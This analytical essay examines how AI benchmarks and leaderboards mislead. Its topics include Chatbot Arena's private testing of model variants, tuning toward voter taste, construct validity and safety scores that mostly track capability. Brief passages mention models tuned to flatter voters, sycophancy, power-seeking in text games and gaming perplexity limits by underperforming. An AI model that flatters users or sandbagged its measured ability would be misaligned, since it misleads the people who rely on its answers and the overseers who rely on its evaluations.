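A developer who removes every test question from the training data can still prepare a model for the test by training it on many similar questions. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Hardt call this "training on the test task". It isn't cheating, and it may make the model more useful, but it makes comparisons with models that weren't trained this way unfair. Untuned baselines cause the same problem, but here the extra effort goes into the training data, where readers can't see it.

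Another form of equal tuning is to give every model the same extra training on examples of the task before testing it. When researchers did this for GSM8K and a benchmark of general knowledge, newer models lost most of their lead over older ones trained with a similar amount of computing power. The lead had apparently come more from practice than from any deeper improvement. But outsiders can use this remedy only on models they can train, and developers keep the inner workings of most leading models private.

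## How Chatbot Arena rewarded private testing and tuning to its voters

Chatbot Arena avoids part of the contamination problem because its visitors write the questions. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023. In each "battle," a visitor types any request, two unnamed language models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie. By 2025 the site's leaderboard had become the standard way to compare chatbots. The project has since become a company, now called Arena.

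### From votes to scores

A plain win rate would be misleading, because a model that mostly meets weak opponents wins more often. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking competitors who haven't all played each other. It gives every language model i a positive strength π_i and assumes that

probability that i beats j = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

A computer then finds the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. Suppose model A wins three quarters of its battles with B, and B wins two thirds of its battles with C. A is then three times as strong as B and six times as strong as C, so the formula predicts that A would beat C in six battles out of seven, even if voters have never compared the two.

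The site converts strengths into points so that a model with ten times the strength of another scores 400 points higher. In this example, A leads B by 191 points and C by 311. Leads near the top are usually much smaller, and *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) shows people publicly celebrating leads of 5 to 20 points. A model with a 20-point lead over another wins about 53% of the time.

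The method depends on a chain of battles connecting every pair of models and on the questions staying similar over time. Each score must also be an unbiased estimate, meaning that its errors average out to zero.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that the site's own practices broke these assumptions. They combined data on 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Eight of the 13 authors had an interest in the outcome because they worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site. The paper discloses that Cohere had entered models, and Cohere's position also gave the team data that outsiders couldn't get.

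The researchers became suspicious when one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in few battles. They asked the operators in November 2024 and learned that some companies were testing several unreleased versions at once. To find out how many versions were being tested, they collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and prompted the anonymous models to identify themselves. By this count, Meta was testing 27 private variants, Google 10 and Amazon 7. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for images. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories.

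These counts are approximate, because language models can be wrong about who made them. Meta's count was also likely to be high in this period, because the company was about to release its Llama 4 models. In April 2025 an experimental version of one of them, Maverick, reached second place, but Meta released a different version to the public. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the experimental version "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

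In its reply to the paper, Arena denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that large companies submit more because they build more. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, more than for OpenAI or xAI, though Singh and colleagues say that Cohere had never tested privately before their own experiments. Arena added that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, but promised to state explicitly that everyone may test several variants, which the old policy evidently hadn't made clear.

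### How much a company could gain

A company that publishes only its best variant can gain in two ways. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be an overestimate, an effect called the winner's curse, and this breaks the assumption that estimates are unbiased. The variants may also really differ in quality, and choosing the better one is a legitimate use of a test.

Singh and colleagues simulated a group of variants whose true scores averaged 1,200. In their summary of the findings, testing 10 variants raised the best score by about 100 points, but in the main text, testing 20 raised it by only about 50. The larger figure may be left over from an earlier version of the simulation. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators objected that that earlier version drew scores from a bell curve, so the gain depended entirely on the width the researchers chose for the curve. They also said it mixed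 up luck with real differences between variants.

The operators ran their own simulation, based on real Arena data, in which all the variants were identical and their scores could differ only by chance. When 50 variants received 3,000 votes each, the highest score was about 11 points too high.

A rough calculation supports the operators' figure. If a model wins half of its n battles, its rating has a standard error of about 347/√n points, or 6 points for 3,000 battles. The best of 27 equally good variants would then be rated about 13 points too high on average, and the best of 50 about 14. Luck could therefore move a model past a few close rivals, but not a mediocre model to the top. With that many votes, most of a 50-point gain would have to come from real differences between the variants, at least in how well they please the site's voters.

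Arena also argues, correctly, that luck affects a model's score less as people vote on the released model, but this takes time. If a model has 3,000 votes from private testing and gets 3,000 new ones, and all of them count equally, half of the excess due to luck remains. People also pay the most attention to a model's rank in the days after its release.

The operators stressed that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. Willison found this reply disappointing because it does not address the main complaint, which is that a company can see all its private scores and then release the variant that scored highest.

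In March 2025 Singh and colleagues tried this on the site itself. They submitted two copies of a small Cohere model without telling the operators that the two were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

Arena replied that the gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise, because their margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap. This is correct, but a company that can discard the lower score benefits from that noise. The 38-point gap is harder to attribute to luck alone, although those margins overlap slightly too.

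### Who gets the visitors' requests

A developer that runs its own model for the site sees every request visitors send to that model, so entering more models also brings in more data. Singh and colleagues estimated from the number of battles that Google received 19.2% of all the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%. Together, 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. Some models also appeared far more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in as many as 34% of a day's battles, while no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3%.

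The operators objected that the paper had undercounted open models, which their own statistics put at 40.9%. But the figure they disputed covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings the paper's total to 38.6%, close to Arena's own figure. Arena also said that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. That is a sensible way to run a free chatbot service, but it gives the most data to companies that are already ahead.

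The data is valuable partly because many requests recur. About 7.3% of the requests Cohere's models received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To estimate how much a developer could gain from such data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena battles. They tested the copies on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult requests from the site, with GPT-4o judging each answer against one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

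| Share of training examples from the Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while MMLU scores fell slightly. Arena replied that Arena-Hard differs from the Arena because it has fixed questions and no human voters. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the site's. But a test can match the site's rankings for ordinary models and still overrate a model that has just trained on similar questions. The experiment makes it likely that training on Arena data improves a model's results on the Arena, but it doesn't show by how much.

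It's also unclear whether the improvement was limited to the site. Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting to it, but a model can get better at answering people's everyday requests without learning more facts, and MMLU wouldn't measure that.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also criticized how Chatbot Arena handled models it stopped using. Of the 243 models, 205 had almost disappeared from battles, though the operators listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a score based on old questions, while visitors' interests change. For instance, requests in languages other than English grew from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. In a simulation with four models and a similar shift in questions, retiring one model halfway through changed the ranking of the others. Open models were slightly more likely to disappear, at nearly 90% compared with 80% for proprietary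 ones.

### What the operators changed

The site's operators changed several rules after the dispute. The mid-2025 *Chatbot Arena Policy* from LMArena, as the company was then called, states that all developers may test multiple variants, and promises a public list of retired models from June 15. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the operators began giving more weight in July to battles between models that are rarely paired. In September they added a "preliminary" label for any model that companies had tested anonymously. The label stays until enough people have voted on the public version.

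Arena's 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also addresses the Maverick case. A company that wants a score before a model's official release must confirm in writing that the model it tested is the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard.

However, the operators didn't adopt the change Singh and colleagues considered most urgent, publishing every variant's score permanently. Companies still get those scores privately. Singh and colleagues had also suggested a limit of perhaps three variants at a time, but the policy sets no number and mentions only the system's capacity. A reader of the leaderboard therefore can't tell whether a model was a company's only entry or the best of 30.

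Arena has meanwhile become a large business. In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that its paid evaluation service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Bansal and Maini had warned about evaluators that sell services to the companies they rank, and suggested that such evaluators publicly disclose their financial interests. They were mainly concerned with Scale AI, but Arena has the same conflict of interest whenever a paying customer has a model on the leaderboard.

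In June 2026 the site also added a leaderboard for agents, models that carry out longer tasks. It ranks them using signs such as whether people download the resulting files or have to ask again, so the site no longer depends only on votes for chatbot answers.

### Tuning models to please voters

Private testing would do little harm if the variants that won votes were also the best for other purposes. The operators themselves found reasons to doubt this. In 2024 they wanted to know why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high when Claude models ranked lower than many people expected. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added the style of the answers to the Bradley–Terry model:

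log-odds that A beats B = (A's strength − B's strength) + weight × (A's style − B's style)

Strength is measured on a logarithmic scale. Style covers the answer's length and formatting, such as headings and lists, and each feature has its own weight, estimated from the votes. Suppose two models give equally good answers, but one wins 60% of the time because its answers are longer. The ordinary method would give it a 70-point lead. If longer answers also tend to win in other battles, the adjusted method attributes that lead to length and ranks the two models as equals.

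Length and formatting strongly affected votes, and the ranking changed when the operators adjusted for them. Li and colleagues caution that they analysed ordinary votes and did not run an experiment. A longer answer may win because it explains more, in which case the adjustment removes some credit for real quality as well as for padding.

Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) noticed that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive, so in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* they extended the method to emojis and positive tone. With this adjustment, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok 3 fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Again, cheerful answers could also have been better in other ways.

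These findings show what voters liked, but not that developers acted on it. The best evidence that they did is the experimental version of Maverick, which was customised for human preference and appeared on the leaderboard under the name of a different public model. Bansal and Maini also mention in passing that Google trained its Gemma models on conversations from the site to raise their scores, but they don't measure the effect.

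Much of the change in style might have happened without the Arena. Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If those people also like long, friendly answers, models will become chattier even if nobody looks at a leaderboard. The evidence about agreeableness is even weaker, because the operators' adjustments measure whether an answer sounds positive, not whether it tells people they are right.

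Some people defend tuning for style. *The RLHF Book* (Manning) attributes the very high Arena scores of Meta's earlier Llama 3 to a more fun personality, and argues that making models more fun is a real benefit. The Decoder reported that Arena's operators called it "a positive thing" if testing on the site helps developers match people's preferences.

This defence is reasonable for the voters, but they aren't typical chatbot users. Singh and colleagues say that many are software developers, and cite a sample of 33,000 Arena conversations that included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Companies can also please voters without tricking other users if they offer both groups the same model, but Meta offered them different ones.

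### Researchers who distrust leaderboards

Computer scientists know about many of these problems. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists, mostly doctoral students, whom they recruited through the University of Waterloo in Canada and personal contacts. All eight doubted that leaderboards were reliable. Seven mentioned that companies can tune models to fixed benchmarks, and five mentioned that people can manipulate Arena votes. The researchers report that all eight still treated rankings as a rough guide, and one described them as a way to narrow the search for a model.

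The contradiction may be smaller than it seems, because five of the eight knew little or nothing about leaderboards before the study. The interviewer showed them examples, so some were probably describing how they would use a ranking rather than how they had used one. Seven said they chose models mainly on other people's recommendations. Leaderboards could still have influenced those choices indirectly, since the people recommending a model may have looked at a ranking first.

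All eight preferred leaderboards based on human votes to those based on fixed tests, partly because they found votes easier to understand. One said they had no idea what a score of 68% or 72% on MMLU meant. Seven wanted leaderboards to show what each model costs to use.

Pressure to compare with the top models varied by field. All three participants who worked on language said that reviewers expected these comparisons, but those in human-computer interaction and in systems and privacy did not report this. There were only two or three participants from each field, so the evidence is weak, though it fits the complaints about reviewers in machine learning. One participant said that reviewers had asked why a project hadn't used a larger model, when the laboratory didn't have the computers to run one.

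## Whether benchmarks measure what they name, and what this means for safety research

Even a benchmark's makers can find it hard to explain what a score means. They know how many answers a model got right, but people usually want to know something broader, such as whether the model understands language. Nobody can measure understanding directly, the way they can measure height. Social scientists call such a quality a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is named for.

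### A test of "general language understanding"

GLUE, the language benchmark that Dehghani and colleagues examined, stands for General Language Understanding Evaluation. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021), its makers informally asked colleagues to suggest tasks, got 30 suggestions, and dropped those with licensing problems, complicated formats or too little room for improvement. In the rest, a program reads one or two English sentences and classifies them, for example by deciding whether one follows from the other. None of the tasks covers what speakers mean beyond their literal words, so a program could do very well without recognising "It's cold in here" as a possible request to shut the window.

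A high GLUE score is therefore good evidence that a program can classify sentences in these ways, but weaker evidence that it understands language. This matters because not everyone reads the scores that narrowly. When a Microsoft program beat the human score on GLUE's successor in January 2021, the company called the result "an important milestone toward general AI".

Psychologists have two standard checks for this problem, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies to AI. Tests of the same quality should give similar results (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other qualities (discriminant validity). The usual model behind both checks is roughly

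score = weight × underlying ability + peculiarities of the test + luck

Mathematics benchmarks that rank models in much the same way probably measure a common ability, but that ability may not be mathematical if the benchmarks agree just as closely with a reading test.

### The case against "general" benchmarks

Raji and colleagues think no fixed dataset can measure a general ability. Their title refers to a children's book in which Grover, a monster from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. It has rooms for carrots and for things that can tickle you, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. They think adding tasks to a benchmark wouldn't make it a measure of general ability, just as adding rooms wouldn't make the museum contain everything.

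Critics of general benchmarks accept the common task method as DARPA first used it. Those contests tested practical jobs, such as transcribing speech, so people could check whether the test resembled the job. Making the same check for "understanding" would require a theory of what understanding consists of, and the makers of general benchmarks mostly chose tasks that were easy to obtain. The data also reflect particular places. In a 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the pictures came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Searches in Hindi would have found quite different pictures of weddings and even spices.

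Averaging scores across tasks is also a problem because different tasks need different levels of accuracy, a point Raji and colleagues take from the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff. An accuracy of 80% may be enough for a botanist sorting irises, but someone deciding whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat needs at least 99%. The average of the two scores is of little use to either person.

Raji and colleagues would keep benchmarks for well-defined tasks and study broader abilities in other ways, such as analysing a system's errors or writing test items that cover a skill systematically. Their criticism of benchmark names is convincing, and grand names are still common. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) introduces 2,500 closed-ended academic questions under the name Humanity's Last Exam. But a haphazard set of tasks can still predict how well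 a model will do on other tasks, just as school grades tell employers something even though exams cover only part of a subject. Researchers need experiments to find out whether a particular benchmark predicts performance beyond its own tasks.

### What reviewers let through

In *Measuring what Matters*, the largest review of language-model benchmarks so far, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked at how often benchmark makers check such things. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024, for language-model benchmarks. A language model and then 29 human experts removed unsuitable papers, which left 445.

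Most of the papers (78%) defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their questions from data that happened to be available, and another 27% took some. Such questions can mislead, as when a mathematics exam for students without calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model that passes it may still fail with larger numbers.

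Bean and colleagues use the GSM8K benchmark to show how a score can be valid for one claim but not another. They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics problems. People also cite it as a test of logical reasoning, but its questions require reading comprehension and arithmetic as well. Nobody separated the three skills, so a model could improve its score by getting better at any of them.

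Only one expert coded most of the papers. When two experts coded the same 46 papers, their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.52 out of 1, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. But every paper it covers had passed review at a leading conference, and almost half gave no evidence of validity, so reviewers evidently didn't require such evidence.

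### Nearly tied on an index, far apart at work

Epoch AI's index is meant to measure general capability. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of it. Epoch AI also gave these two and four other models tasks from its own work, and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

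In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported an earlier round in which the previous models from the same companies, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's new model scored higher on the index than its predecessor but did no better at Epoch's work, while Anthropic's improved at both. Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why benchmark scores may not match performance at work. Benchmark makers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on benchmarks. The work tasks, which include graphic design and planning research projects, also require a model to gather background information and use tools.

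A single overall score can also hide which model is better at a particular kind of task. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1, but on the software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164.

Epoch's tasks aren't a neutral measure of "real work" either, because staff at one research organisation set the standard. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, chip design and biology, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they considered it bad at software engineering. Both tests are presented as covering valuable work, but a different model does better on each. An employer would learn more from trying both models on its own tasks.

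### Right once and right every time

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) criticize ordinary benchmarks for giving a model credit for getting an answer right on one try. Someone who wants to automate a routine job needs a model that gets it right every time. The researchers, who work at Google, wrote easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of several models failed it and at least three out of four people solved it. They also wrote three variants of each, which made 136 families of four questions.

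Each of 18 models tried every question six times. The main score is the chance that four attempts drawn at random from the six are all correct, for all four questions in a family. For a question that a model got right c times out of six,

chance that all four are correct = (ways to choose 4 of the c correct attempts) / (ways to choose 4 of 6)

One mistake in six attempts lowers a question's score from 1 to 5/15, or one third. The family's score is the product of its four question scores.

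| Test | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's own work | 82% | 65% |
| Humanity's First Exam, single tries | 93.4% | 97.8% |
| Humanity's First Exam, all 16 attempts correct | 73.7% | 92.4% |

On Humanity's First Exam, the two models rank in the opposite order from their ranking on Epoch's work test. One reason may be that more than half the exam's questions include a picture, and visual errors caused 73% of the wrong answers across all models. But GPT-6.2 Astra also led clearly on mathematics and symbols. Fable 5.2 sometimes refused to answer, but counting all its refusals and cut-off answers as correct would raise its consistent score only to 76.9%.

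Kelly and colleagues interpret the gap between getting at least one answer in a family right and getting them all right as a lack of reliability. That term is misleading for the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, because its answers hardly varied. It had a 97.9% chance of getting a question right at least once in four tries and a 97.5% chance of getting it right all four times. It seems to have failed about 11 of the 544 questions nearly every time, enough to explain almost all of its shortfall. Running the model again wouldn't reveal these errors, because it would usually repeat them. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions they always failed and half from answers that varied between attempts.

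The comparison with people is also incomplete. On single tries at the original questions, people were right 90.8% of the time. The best models did better, but the people worked without calculators. Nobody asked them to answer all four versions several times, so we don't know how consistent they would have been.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

A company can cite a good safety score as a reason to trust its model, so it matters whether the score reflects safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. If they do, a company could train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, which the researchers call "safetywashing".

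They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and put all the benchmarks on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most, and used each model's total on that combination as its capability score. They scored every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

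| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resisting prompts designed to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
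| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The first three safety benchmarks correlated with capability at least as strongly as capability benchmarks correlated with one another, which was 0.68 on average. Chatbot Arena, also used to measure alignment with human preferences, had a correlation of 0.62 with capability. Overall, about half the safety benchmarks mainly tracked capability.

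Measures of calibration show how this can happen. A well-calibrated model that says it is 70% sure is right 70% of the time. One popular measure, the Brier score, is in effect the sum of two terms:

Brier score = calibration error + p × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of answers that are right, and lower scores are better. (If the model's confidence varies, both terms are averages over its levels of confidence.) Suppose one model gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, but its Brier score is 0.24. Another gives every answer 95% confidence and is right 90% of the time. It is overconfident, but its Brier score is about 0.09 because it is more accurate. Among the language models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.96 for Brier scores and 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

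Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, which is easy and useful. A high correlation suggests that safety researchers may achieve more by working on problems that scaling up models won't solve, but it doesn't make the property unimportant. Truthful answers matter even if larger models give them anyway. The correlations are calculated across different models, so they can't show whether a particular technique makes one model safer without making it more capable. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so some of the figures may differ for newer ones.

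A low correlation with capability proves even less, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, because a benchmark that gave models random scores would have almost none. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* therefore also requires benchmarks meant to measure the same quality to agree with one another. A safety benchmark that passes both checks is much harder to dismiss.

The capability score partly counters Raji and colleagues' argument. One combination of benchmarks accounted for 71% of the variation among the chat models, so broad tests do measure something that models share. But these models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of the time. A measure that easily separates models across that range can still miss large differences between two leading models, such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

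### Whether "aligned" has a right answer

Lotfi and colleagues worry that ranking eliminates ideas before anyone finds a use for them. They think a deeper problem for safety research is that people disagree about what counts as "aligned" or "interpretable" and have to decide through discussion. By contrast, whether a photograph contains a bird doesn't depend on who is judging, and the rules of Go are fixed before a game begins. Decades of experience showed that better scores on capability benchmarks usually went with real progress, but nobody has shown this for alignment. Lotfi and colleagues argue that if researchers start competing on an alignment benchmark now, they will make rapid progress towards whichever definition became popular first.

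As one example of disagreement, they cite Alexandra Chouldechova's 2017 work on fairness. Suppose a program predicts who will commit another crime in two groups of 100 people. In the first group 50 people will reoffend, and in the second 20 will. The program catches 80% of the reoffenders in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. It treats the groups equally on these two measures, but it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in the first group who won't reoffend (20%) and only 4 of the 80 in the second (5%). When the groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect program can equalise all three figures, and data can't settle which of them matters most.

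The example also shows why measurement is useful, because people could find the conflict only after they had defined each kind of fairness precisely. Once they choose a definition, they can score a system against it. Some other safety properties are even easier to specify. Researchers can check as a matter of fact whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. They can also check whether it changes a correct answer after the user disagrees, although people still have to decide how much such changes matter.

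Capability also has less of a fixed ground truth than the argument suggests. Experts disagreed about many of ImageNet's labels, and Chatbot Arena depends entirely on preferences. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks, of which about 166 had contested definitions. Only about 36 of the 445 concerned alignment, so most of the contested definitions must have belonged to other subjects. The difference between capability and safety seems to be one of degree, though it may be large.

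Working without shared measures has also failed. AI researchers' arguments went unsettled before DARPA's contests, and the same could happen in safety research. Ren and colleagues list plausible arguments for and against working on several safety problems, and found that such arguments poorly predicted which benchmarks tracked capability. They also complain that people treat research as safety work because a famous safety researcher did it. Without measurements, people would probably rely even more on reputation.

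Lotfi and colleagues accept that safety research needs measures, but they object to using a measure to decide which research survives before anyone has checked it against the goal. They also warn that governments are starting to write benchmarks into regulation, where mistakes are much harder to correct. Ren and colleagues, by contrast, want measurement to replace what they call alignment theory, meaning long chains of argument from imagined risks to research topics. Their own results are a reason for caution, since half the measures they examined mostly tracked something else. Researchers could learn more by testing whether a safety score predicts how often a model later causes trouble in use.

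### Perplexity as a limit

AI companies are already debating a measure that could affect what they build. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, the measure of text prediction that Melis and colleagues used to compare the LSTM with its rivals:

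perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that gave each of those words a probability of one in 20 would have a perplexity of 20.

Perplexity has some advantages as a measure. The next word in a text is a known fact, so nobody has to judge the answers, and the score can show small improvements. But it measures how well a model predicts text, while the proposed limits concern what a model can do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

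Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A laboratory close to a limit on text prediction could therefore put more of its effort into reinforcement learning and stay within the rules. The limit would also be easier to game than a leaderboard, because a company would benefit from making its model look worse than it is, rather than better, and almost anyone can make a model worse at predicting text.

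OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors, and each has an interest in rules that suit its own methods. But they could test much of their disagreement by taking models with the same perplexity, some trained with far more reinforcement learning than others, and comparing how well the models do at the dangerous tasks that worry both companies.
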